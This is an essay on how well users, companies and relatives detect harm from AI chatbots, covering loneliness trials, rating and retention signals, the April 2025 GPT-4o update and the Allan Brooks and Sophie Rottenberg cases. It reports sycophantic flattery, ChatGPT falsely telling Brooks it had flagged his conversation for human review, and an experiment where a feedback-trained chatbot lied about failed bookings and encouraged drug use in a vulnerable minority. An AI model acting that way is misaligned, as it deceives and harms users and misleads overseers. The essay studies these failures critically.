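Unlike the participants in the sycophancy study, these people knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to help them. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and nearly a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had broken the ban. Neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly.

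The results also suggest caution about self-report. Two weeks afterwards, people from the two-week group reported using ChatGPT much less than the others did. Usage records, which roughly half of participants shared, showed no significant difference. The records varied too much to prove the ratings wrong, but giving up AI may have changed what people said about their habits more than the habits themselves. Zhao and colleagues had no similar records to check the loneliness scores against.

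### Evidence that companions help

Lonely people may have more to gain from a chatbot than the typical participant in these trials. In De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from about 34 to 27 with the chatbot and from 38 to 31 with another person. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. Each of these groups had fewer than 60 people. In a larger experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness averaged about 37 before a conversation and 31 after. They were less lonely after talking to it than people who only filled in a daily survey, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

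De Freitas and colleagues then compared a caring companion with a matter-of-fact assistant and with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion reduced loneliness the most, and they attributed this mainly to people feeling heard.

Users can overlook this benefit too. In the 15-minute experiment, people felt considerably less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had predicted. An observer who assumes that a machine cannot comfort anyone may also be underestimating the benefit.

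The week-long experiment also shows why a comparison group matters even when users improve. Loneliness fell from day to day among people with the companion, but it fell at least as fast among those with no chatbot. The researchers suggest that both groups may have experienced the daily questions as a kind of care. Anyone who felt better by the end of the week and credited only the companion would have been wrong. The experiment is good evidence that each conversation brings relief, but it does not show that the relief builds up.

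Whether a companion helps also depends on what the person would otherwise do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though the chatbot improved negative mood more than the journal did. A student who felt better after each chat was right about her mood but could still have missed something that would have helped her more. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

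In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, though the trial was probably too small to detect effects as small as those in the sycophancy study. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika, which is evidence against treating companions as inherently addictive.

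### Heavier and longer use

Talking to an AI for a few minutes a day on a researcher's schedule is a mild version of an AI relationship. People at home choose when to talk, often when they are upset, and some talk for hours. Still, a month in a study may resemble ordinary use more than one would expect. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of the chatbot had begun to move closer to their view of their own companion.

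So far the trials give limited support to the idea that memory makes a real relationship with a chatbot more powerful than these experiments suggest. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had neither. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, but changes in how close, competent and useful the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use. In the British trial, memory made people see the chatbot as more of a friend but had no measurable effect on their health or enjoyment.

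*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of everyday ChatGPT use, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not establish whether it made people more or less lonely. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

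The study could compare different kinds of use. People told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The more widely quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the results are also weak evidence about extreme users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper covering more than 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If serious harm is concentrated among such people, an average across ordinary users could easily hide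 it.

Two studies from 2026 lasted about a year, but neither was an experiment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who kept up heavy or intimate use reported spending less time with others in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start. These links were small, and the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappiness may have come first and led people to withdraw. The heaviest users at the start, who are of most interest here, were also less likely to return for the second survey.

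The other study, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. It found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated, as measured by a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, increased use did not predict feeling less connected later, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

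If both findings are right, loneliness leads people to chatbots, and the chatbots gradually make it worse. A user in that cycle would have good reason to think the chatbot was helping. She would open the app feeling lonely and close it feeling better, much as people did in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. As her loneliness grew, she would seem to need the conversations more.

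## What do ratings, retention figures and complaints miss?

A lonely woman talks to a chatbot every evening, for longer each month, and sometimes presses the thumbs-up button. She looks like a satisfied customer to the company that runs the app, but the company cannot see that she is lonelier than she was a year ago.

Much of what companies know about people's relationships with AI comes from ratings, surveys, complaints and whether users keep coming back. All of this feedback depends on the user's judgement. If she doesn't notice a harm, or notices it and accepts it, her feedback may look the same as if nothing were wrong, or even better.

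### What each signal depends on

A thumbs-down records a harm only if the user notices the problem around the time she reads the answer. She will probably notice if a recipe leaves out the flour. But if a chatbot drafts a message to her sister that causes a rift two weeks later, she would have to find the old conversation and rate it again.

People also rate few messages, and they do so at particular moments. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the Meta AI chatbot, where users can add a heart to a message and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing a chatbot in public use, reports that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end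 of a conversation too, when flattery and good wishes are common. They often left early clarifying questions unrated, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. For the man who asks about his brother, the most useful reply may be to ask what the brother said, but he probably won't give that reply a positive rating.

Surveys can cover sleep, friends and mood, so they are better suited to detecting slow harms than a rating button under an answer. But users can't report a loss they have no way of knowing about, like the one in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. Surveys of current users also leave out anyone who quit because the relationship went badly.

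Companies could solve part of this problem with the A/B tests they often run before releasing a new version, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. If they also asked both groups about their lives a few months later, they could detect average losses that individual users cannot. The usual measures are quicker to collect. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

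Return visits are evidence of benefit if people stay away from things that are bad for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who gave roughly this reason for tracking them, saying that a return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often right for a tool, since people abandon a translation program that makes mistakes. In an AI relationship, the daily visitor could be someone the chatbot is helping through a divorce, someone who has lost touch with her friends, or someone who no longer enjoys the conversations but still wants them. Harm reduces return visits only if it drives people away, and it increases them when the chatbot takes the place of other company. Return visits can also fall for a good reason, as when a man gets over his divorce, stops needing the chatbot and is counted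 as a lost user.

Complaints require more of the user than ratings or retention figures do. She has to notice a loss, trace it to the chatbot, think it worth reporting and find where to report it, and then someone at the company has to understand what she means. Users who endorse a harm don't report it because they don't see it as a loss. A woman who stays up past 1 a.m. talking to her chatbot sees nothing to complain about, and would be more likely to complain if the company cut her off at midnight.

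Combining several signals may not catch what each one misses, because they tend to miss the same people. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a measure of satisfaction partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is good evidence that people return to what they like, but it cannot show that what they like is good for them, because a user who is unaware of a harm will both give hearts and return.

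### How users rated risky conversations

The most direct evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues used two collections of conversations. They estimated how common disempowerment potential is from a random sample of 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 of distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 of distorted actions. Rates were far higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

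To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers analysed 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. Conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false, with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", also had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it wrote, and then regretted it.

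This contrast matters more than the high ratings alone, which might only mean that people enjoy talking about personal things. Something seems to have gone wrong for both groups. Some of the users with false beliefs had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, with consequences including lost money, legal trouble and isolation. Most of them still held the belief. If ratings reflected harm, both groups should have given low ratings, but only the users who had recognised the harm did.

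But some of the contrast follows from the definitions. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations, and told it to count an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or said that the action did not reflect their own judgement. Users who have just said this are unlikely to give the chatbot a thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the model did not have to find regret and could accept thanks for a new insight as evidence, which makes grateful users more likely to be included. The size of the gap is therefore little guide to how much recognising a harm lowers a rating. The researchers still found that people can show signs of serious harm in a conversation and rate it highly. A company that averages its ratings will count that conversation as a success.

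Some of these users may also have been right. The sorting model classified beliefs as false or unfounded using only the transcript. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. If a woman becomes convinced that her husband is hiding something, and he is, the chatbot has helped her and her thumbs-up is deserved.

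The sorting was imperfect in other ways. In a test on 50 conversations, the model and a person chose the same level of risk 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The researchers could test the model's judgements about actual harm on only a handful of examples, because such cases are rare. They found no examples of distorted value judgements that users later disowned, either for testing or in the 1.5 million conversations, so the low ratings reported for that group deserve little weight.

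The ratings have limits too. People choose whether to give one, and they probably do so most often when an answer is unusually good or bad. The researchers treated each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation, although the user may have been reacting to the last line. The users also weren't shown a different answer for comparison, so the man who gave a thumbs-up to a one-sided verdict on his brother might have liked a fair one just as much. Cheng and colleagues partly fill that gap with experiments in which approving answers got higher ratings than disapproving ones. Differences in subject matter are a less likely explanation for the pattern in the ratings, because Sharma and colleagues report that it was consistent across subjects.

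During the study, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7%. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose. The models were improving at the same time, and people who get working code have less reason to press thumbs-down, so we can't conclude that the risk caused the higher ratings. But an employee who looked only at the ratings would have seen the product improving and missed the increase in risk.

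The popularity of a subject can mislead in the same way. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of the mental health conversations carried a risk, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The mental health correlation doesn't establish that people are drawn to conversations that disempower them, because both figures rose during the year, and any two rising figures will correlate. Sharma and colleagues add that the same pattern would also appear if users disliked the risk in every subject but disliked it less in some than in others.

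### How complaints can fall while harm rises

The number of complaints about a harm depends on how many people suffer it, what share of them recognise it, and what share of those complain. A change to the chatbot can affect the first two in opposite directions. The table compares two versions of a chatbot, each with a million users. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

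| | Version A | Version B, more flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Users who suffer harm | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of them who recognise it | 10% | 4% |
| Number who recognise it | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of those who complain | 20% | 20% |
| Complaints | 200 | 160 |

Version B harms twice as many people but gets a fifth fewer complaints. The number of people with unrecognised harm rises from 9,000 to 19,200. Complaints fall in this example because the share of harmed people who recognise the harm drops by more than half, while the number harmed only doubles. If 5% of the people harmed by version B had recognised it, the two versions would have drawn the same number of complaints.

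Flattery could plausibly work this way, since it tends to make people surer that they are right. But recognition can also rise. Suppose a newspaper runs a series on sycophantic chatbots, and the share of version A's harmed users who recognise the harm rises from 10% to 20%. Complaints double to 400, though the chatbot is no worse.

Complaints from unharmed users can outnumber complaints about harm. If one in a thousand of version A's other 990,000 users writes in because they dislike its tone, the company gets 990 complaints about tone and 200 about harm. The company can't estimate the amount of harm from complaints without knowing what share of harmed users recognise the harm, and it can learn that only by finding harmed users in some other way.

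Average ratings can also miss serious harm that people do notice. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's ratings are positive, and then 1% of its users are seriously harmed and give it a thumbs-down every time. If they rate as often as everyone else, the positive share falls to 79.2%. Claude's monthly figure fell by more than two points between August and September 2025 and recovered in October, so a fall of less than one point would be very hard to distinguish from such variation.

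### When the same signals shape the chatbot

So far, user feedback has only failed to reveal a harm. Training a chatbot on that feedback can also cause one.

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages users would give a heart, then trained a chatbot using three rewards: predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. They gave randomly chosen users one of three versions, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although the version with the small weight lost little helpfulness. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and when the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also gave refusals lower scores, even when refusing was right, because people rarely give a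 heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

A shower of hearts is easy to spot and probably harmless, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone was worse off. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue were unsuitable as direct rewards, partly because the models making them learned shortcuts. For example, romantic role-play has a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from image-making, so a model can predict ratings quite well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the quality of the answer. The developers still use the predictions, but only as extra scores for ranking possible answers.

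*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that explored what might happen if feedback were the only reward. Language models played the users and rated a small chatbot's answers. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collecting new ratings each round. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel for users who could not see that the booking had failed. These users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

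In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about urges such as drug use. The researchers made 98% of them reward sensible advice and 2% reward encouragement to act on the urges. The chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups by what users told it about themselves. It kept giving sensible advice to the 98% and encouraged the harmful behaviour in the rest, which maximised its ratings because both groups got the answers they approved of. The trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because the test questions did not resemble what the 2% typed.

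Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop this behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

No real people took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. Companies also combine user feedback with other rewards, as Meta did. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce a chatbot that treats nearly everyone well and harms a few users who like it, but not how likely this is in a commercial product.

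Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which is closer to commercial practice. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by having the user ask the chatbot to make a decision for them. Claude produced 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering. The researchers then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest, first from a few candidates and then from progressively more. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them.

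That is better than users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest, since those favoured the risky conversations, but it also means that this preference model offered little protection. In one example, a tired user with a report due at 5 p.m. had not eaten and asked the chatbot to "just decide". One reply ordered the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes, and scored 0.84. Another gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user, and scored −0.14. The researchers counted the first as disempowering. Many people would reasonably prefer it, since being told to eat takes no important choice away from them. A preference model that penalised every such answer would make chatbots tiresome to use and would not give users any more freedom.

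### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

When OpenAI developed its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, good figures conflicted with a less measurable worry. The company had narrowed many versions of the model down to a few and tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure inside the company.

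The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. They thought this version did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too heavily. In its own, milder account, OpenAI says only that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against good results. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

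Complaints then proved useful by exposing the problem that the tests had missed. Many of the most vocal users hated the new version and objected at once. One mocked it by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI soon decided to withdraw the update.

But these complaints came from people who had recognized the flattery, and they led OpenAI to withdraw only the most blatant version. The company went back to its March release, which hundreds of millions of people continued to use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to include that release when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had also begun to get strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These emails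 praised ChatGPT, but they were among the first warnings of what was happening to some users.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that judged the models by complaints alone could easily have concluded that the change had made things worse. The complaints are evidence that some users may have lost something valuable, but they are poor evidence about which model was better for users as a whole.

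OpenAI said that it would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, it also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with harms that people come to regret, such as the message that caused a rift with a sister. It would do less for the lonely woman, who may be as satisfied with her chatbot in a year as she is now.

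### Allan Brooks

Ratings, retention figures and complaints may reveal little about even an extreme harm, as the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, shows. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He had no history of mental illness, according to Nolan (2025) in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*. He held this belief for about three weeks and spent some 300 hours talking with ChatGPT, or roughly 14 hours a day. Measured by usage, he would have been one of its most devoted customers.

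He got out of it with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Fortune (2025) reports that he was shaken, felt betrayed by the technology and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. He now recognised the harm and traced it to ChatGPT, which most people in the example above never do, and he wanted to complain.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it would pass the conversation on for internal review. When Brooks asked whether that was true, it assured him that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had raised another one itself. A few hours later it told him that the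 conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether any automatic alert exists.

If Brooks had believed it, his complaint would have ended there, and he would have thought that the company knew. But he was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He replied that his report was serious and asked for the safety or legal team. The next response explained that chatbots make mistakes and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote again, with files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had read them. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous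 number of messages and that many support workers are not equipped to help someone in crisis. Even so, a count of serious complaints would probably have left out his, which was one of the clearest OpenAI could have received.

The conversation itself contained plenty of evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a set of classifiers, automatic tests that label messages for signs of emotional dependence and similar patterns. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's transcript months after the events. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Futurism. Nothing indicates that OpenAI was running these classifiers on users' conversations at the time, and it had made no commitment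 to do so.

Classifiers are useful because they do not rely on the user to notice anything. They would have given the same result in the second week, when Brooks was still convinced, as after he had changed his mind. But they detect how a chatbot talks, which is only a clue to harm. Unwavering agreement may be exactly what a woman who has left a violent husband needs. Adler also applied the classifiers to a case he already knew was terrible, so his figures do not show how often they would flag conversations with people who are well.

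OpenAI has since searched users' conversations for signs of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in a sample analysed after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. This kind of search can find someone who types that the fate of the world is in his hands, but it is much less likely to find the man who is drifting away from his brother, because he sounds calm and reasonable and his brother's side of the story never appears in the chat.

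## What can family and friends see that the user cannot?

The man who asks a chatbot about each quarrel has a brother who knows things that aren't in the chats. The brother remembers what he himself actually said, and he has noticed that the phone calls stopped in the spring. But he has never read the chatbot's answers and may not know they exist.

Relatives and friends can often see that someone's behaviour has changed, sometimes before the person does. They are much less able to tell how the person feels, or whether a chatbot has anything to do with the change.

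### Reports from users and from people close to them

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 first-hand reports, in which people described harm to their own mental health that they linked to a chatbot, with 90 second-hand reports, in which people described such harm to someone they knew. Parents, siblings and children wrote 40 of the second-hand reports, partners wrote 27, and friends wrote only 8. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people affected by AI delusions, collected all the reports through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians read each report and recorded what it mentioned. Just over half of all the reports described delusions.

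| Mentioned in the report | Users (95) | Relatives, friends and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Encouragement of harm by the chatbot | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |

The two rows about heavy use show how the same behaviour can look different to the user and to his family. The researchers defined intensive use as use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that ran overnight or lasted at least eight hours, which a wife can observe. They defined compulsive use as trouble controlling use, combined with either putting it before other activities or continuing despite recognising the harm. The wife may see her husband at the laptop at dawn, but only he knows that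 he meant to stop at eleven. Encouragement of harm is even harder for her to detect because it happens inside the conversation.

In psychiatry, insight is a person's awareness that their experiences or beliefs may be symptoms of illness. The study's design explains part of the gap in this row. Like complaints, first-hand reports come only from people who have recognised a harm, so the 21 users who described losing insight had probably regained at least part of it. A user who still believes he has freed a conscious machine will appear in the data only if a relative writes in. Other results fit this explanation. More than a quarter of the second-hand reports described ongoing symptoms, compared with 6.3% of the first-hand ones, and all eight reports of recovery came from users.

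These percentages don't measure how much a user or a relative misses, because the two sets of reports are about different people. The users who reported on themselves had a median age of 30, against 38 in the second-hand reports, and 31.6% of them mentioned companionship as a reason for using the chatbot, against 7.8%. The difference in companionship could be real, or the relatives may not have known the reason. A better study would ask users and their own relatives about the same period.

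The two groups also filled in different forms. The relatives' form included a question about whether the person had isolated themselves, and listed isolation again among the harms to tick. It had no questions about what the chatbot had said or about earlier diagnoses. Only 8.9% of second-hand reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of first-hand reports. That gap is wider than the one for insight, and it probably reflects little more than the difference in forms. The gap in compulsive use is harder to attribute to the forms, since relatives could tick "addictions" as a harm.

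Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may have reported more severe or more conspicuous cases. All four reports of suicide were necessarily second-hand. But hospital admission rates were similar, at 20.0% for users and 22.2% for the people relatives described, so severity alone is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

Nobody verified the reports, and everyone who sent one already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so a mistaken relative would count as one more case. According to The Logic, the project's staff and volunteers also look for stories of harm on Reddit and other forums and send out questionnaires. The reports are useful for learning what relatives notice when they think something has gone wrong, but not for measuring how often relatives are right.

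### Who knows what about a person

Psychologists have tested how well people know one another by comparing their judgements with measurements of the person. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, in which the accuracy of people's judgements of themselves and their friends depends on how easily others can observe a trait and how desirable or undesirable it is. People should judge their own anxiety better than their friends can, because anxiety is mostly hidden. Friends should be better judges of a person's intelligence, because most people badly want to be intelligent and so find it hard to judge their own.

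To test the model, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings from their friends and from strangers. The participants took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. According to her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), people rated their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. There was no difference for talkativeness, which everyone can see.

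In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, Vazire explains that some participants overestimated themselves on traits such as intelligence and others underestimated themselves, so their self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Vanity therefore does not fully explain their errors. Their friends and relatives were often more flattering, but still gave the highest ratings to the people who scored highest.

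An earlier experiment, Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, is closer to what a worried relative wants to know because it measured everyday behaviour. For four days, 79 people carried a small audio recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and they could not tell when. The researchers compared the recordings with what the participants and their nominated friends and relatives believed about 20 behaviours. The two groups were equally accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

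Some large differences do not show in the averages. For time spent with other people, the correlation was 0.36 for friends and relatives and only 0.14 for the participants themselves, a difference just short of statistical significance. For arguing, participants did clearly better, at 0.28, while friends and relatives did no better than chance. This may be because people argue with only a few of those who know them.

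Even with the higher correlation, judgments will often be wrong. If both the ratings and the behaviour follow a bell curve, friends and relatives who place someone in the less sociable half of the population will be right about 62% of the time, compared with about 54% for the person herself and 50% for a coin toss. Combining the two sets of ratings helps, because each contains information that the other lacks. Adding friends' and relatives' ratings to the participants' own significantly improved the prediction for 7 of the 20 behaviours, and adding the participants' ratings to those of their friends and relatives also did so for 7.

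A later study, *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017), recorded 87 people over two days and found modest evidence that both self-ratings and ratings by others were valid for most traits. But this and the earlier studies concern settled habits, and a worried relative is usually trying to judge a change.

### Company, sleep, money and secrecy

Withdrawal from other people is probably the change relatives are best placed to notice. The retired teacher's daughter remembers how often her mother used to go to the choir, and the recordings suggest that people are poor judges of how much time they spend with others. But the daughter mostly knows about the time her mother spends with her. If her mother has started having lunch with a neighbour, the daughter may see her less often and wrongly conclude that she is withdrawing from everyone.

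It is less clear whether relatives notice lost sleep better than users do. A husband may see a light under the door at 2 a.m., but a daughter in another city will not. In the Human Line reports, users mentioned lost sleep more often than relatives did. Vazire and Mehl's recordings can't help answer this question because participants took the recorder off at night.

Family and friends can sometimes see what a user spends, but they may not be able to tell why. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. Anyone who saw the bill would have known only that he had bought a computer. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but did not know how absorbed in it he had become.

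James was also keeping a secret, because he thought OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if the company found out. A relative can notice that someone closes the laptop whenever she comes in, but she can't tell why from that alone. Secrecy by itself is weak evidence of harm, because people may also hide a chatbot out of shame, to avoid a lecture, or because they consider the conversations private, like a diary.

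People may find it especially hard to see a change in how they treat others. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, Sun and Vazire (2019) had 248 people wear recorders for a week and report four times a day what they were like. Participants could tell when they were being more outgoing or conscientious than usual, but there was weaker evidence that they knew how agreeable they were being. If flattery has made the man less willing to apologise, his brother may well notice first. However, *Believing in one's abilities* reviews tests in which people mostly knew more about their own interpersonal abilities than others did.

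Family and friends are less able to judge a user's thoughts and feelings. If the teacher says that the evening conversations cheer her up, her daughter has little basis for contradicting her. Dependence on a chatbot is a harder case, because the model's two predictions conflict. Other people cannot see a craving, so the user is better placed to know about it, but a craving is also embarrassing, which makes it harder for the user to judge honestly. The reports of compulsive use suggest that users who have recognized a problem know more about it than their relatives do, but they provide no evidence about users who have not recognized one.

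### Sophie Rottenberg

Even relatives who see a change may explain it wrongly. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had left a job in health policy, spent a summer travelling and begun to look for work. That autumn she told her parents she was anxious and sleeping badly, which they thought was natural for someone job hunting. She moved in with them, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression.

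Laura Reiley's daughter had a family that was unusually well prepared. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, and her parents helped her find a therapist and doctors. Reiley noticed that her daughter had often been on her phone for a while before she got up, but it did not occur to Reiley that she was spending hours talking to a chatbot. Her parents, best friend and therapist had no idea that she was suicidal.

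Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found a nearly 1,800-page conversation with ChatGPT. Most of it was about things like recipes and cover letters. But Rottenberg had also asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. It advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist or anyone else.

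Reiley believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have seen more of her distress, and her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can know whether that is true. Reiley also describes her daughter's shame at falling apart after a life of success, and shame can keep people silent even without a chatbot.

The case shows more clearly what a close and well-informed family can miss. Her parents noticed her poor sleep, slow mornings and phone use, but each had an ordinary explanation. Vazire's model predicts that other people will be poor judges of inner states like her suicidal thoughts, and the only full account of those thoughts was in a log that nobody else had read. OpenAI has since added an optional feature that can alert a contact the user has chosen, though the alert does not include the conversation.

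### When relatives are wrong

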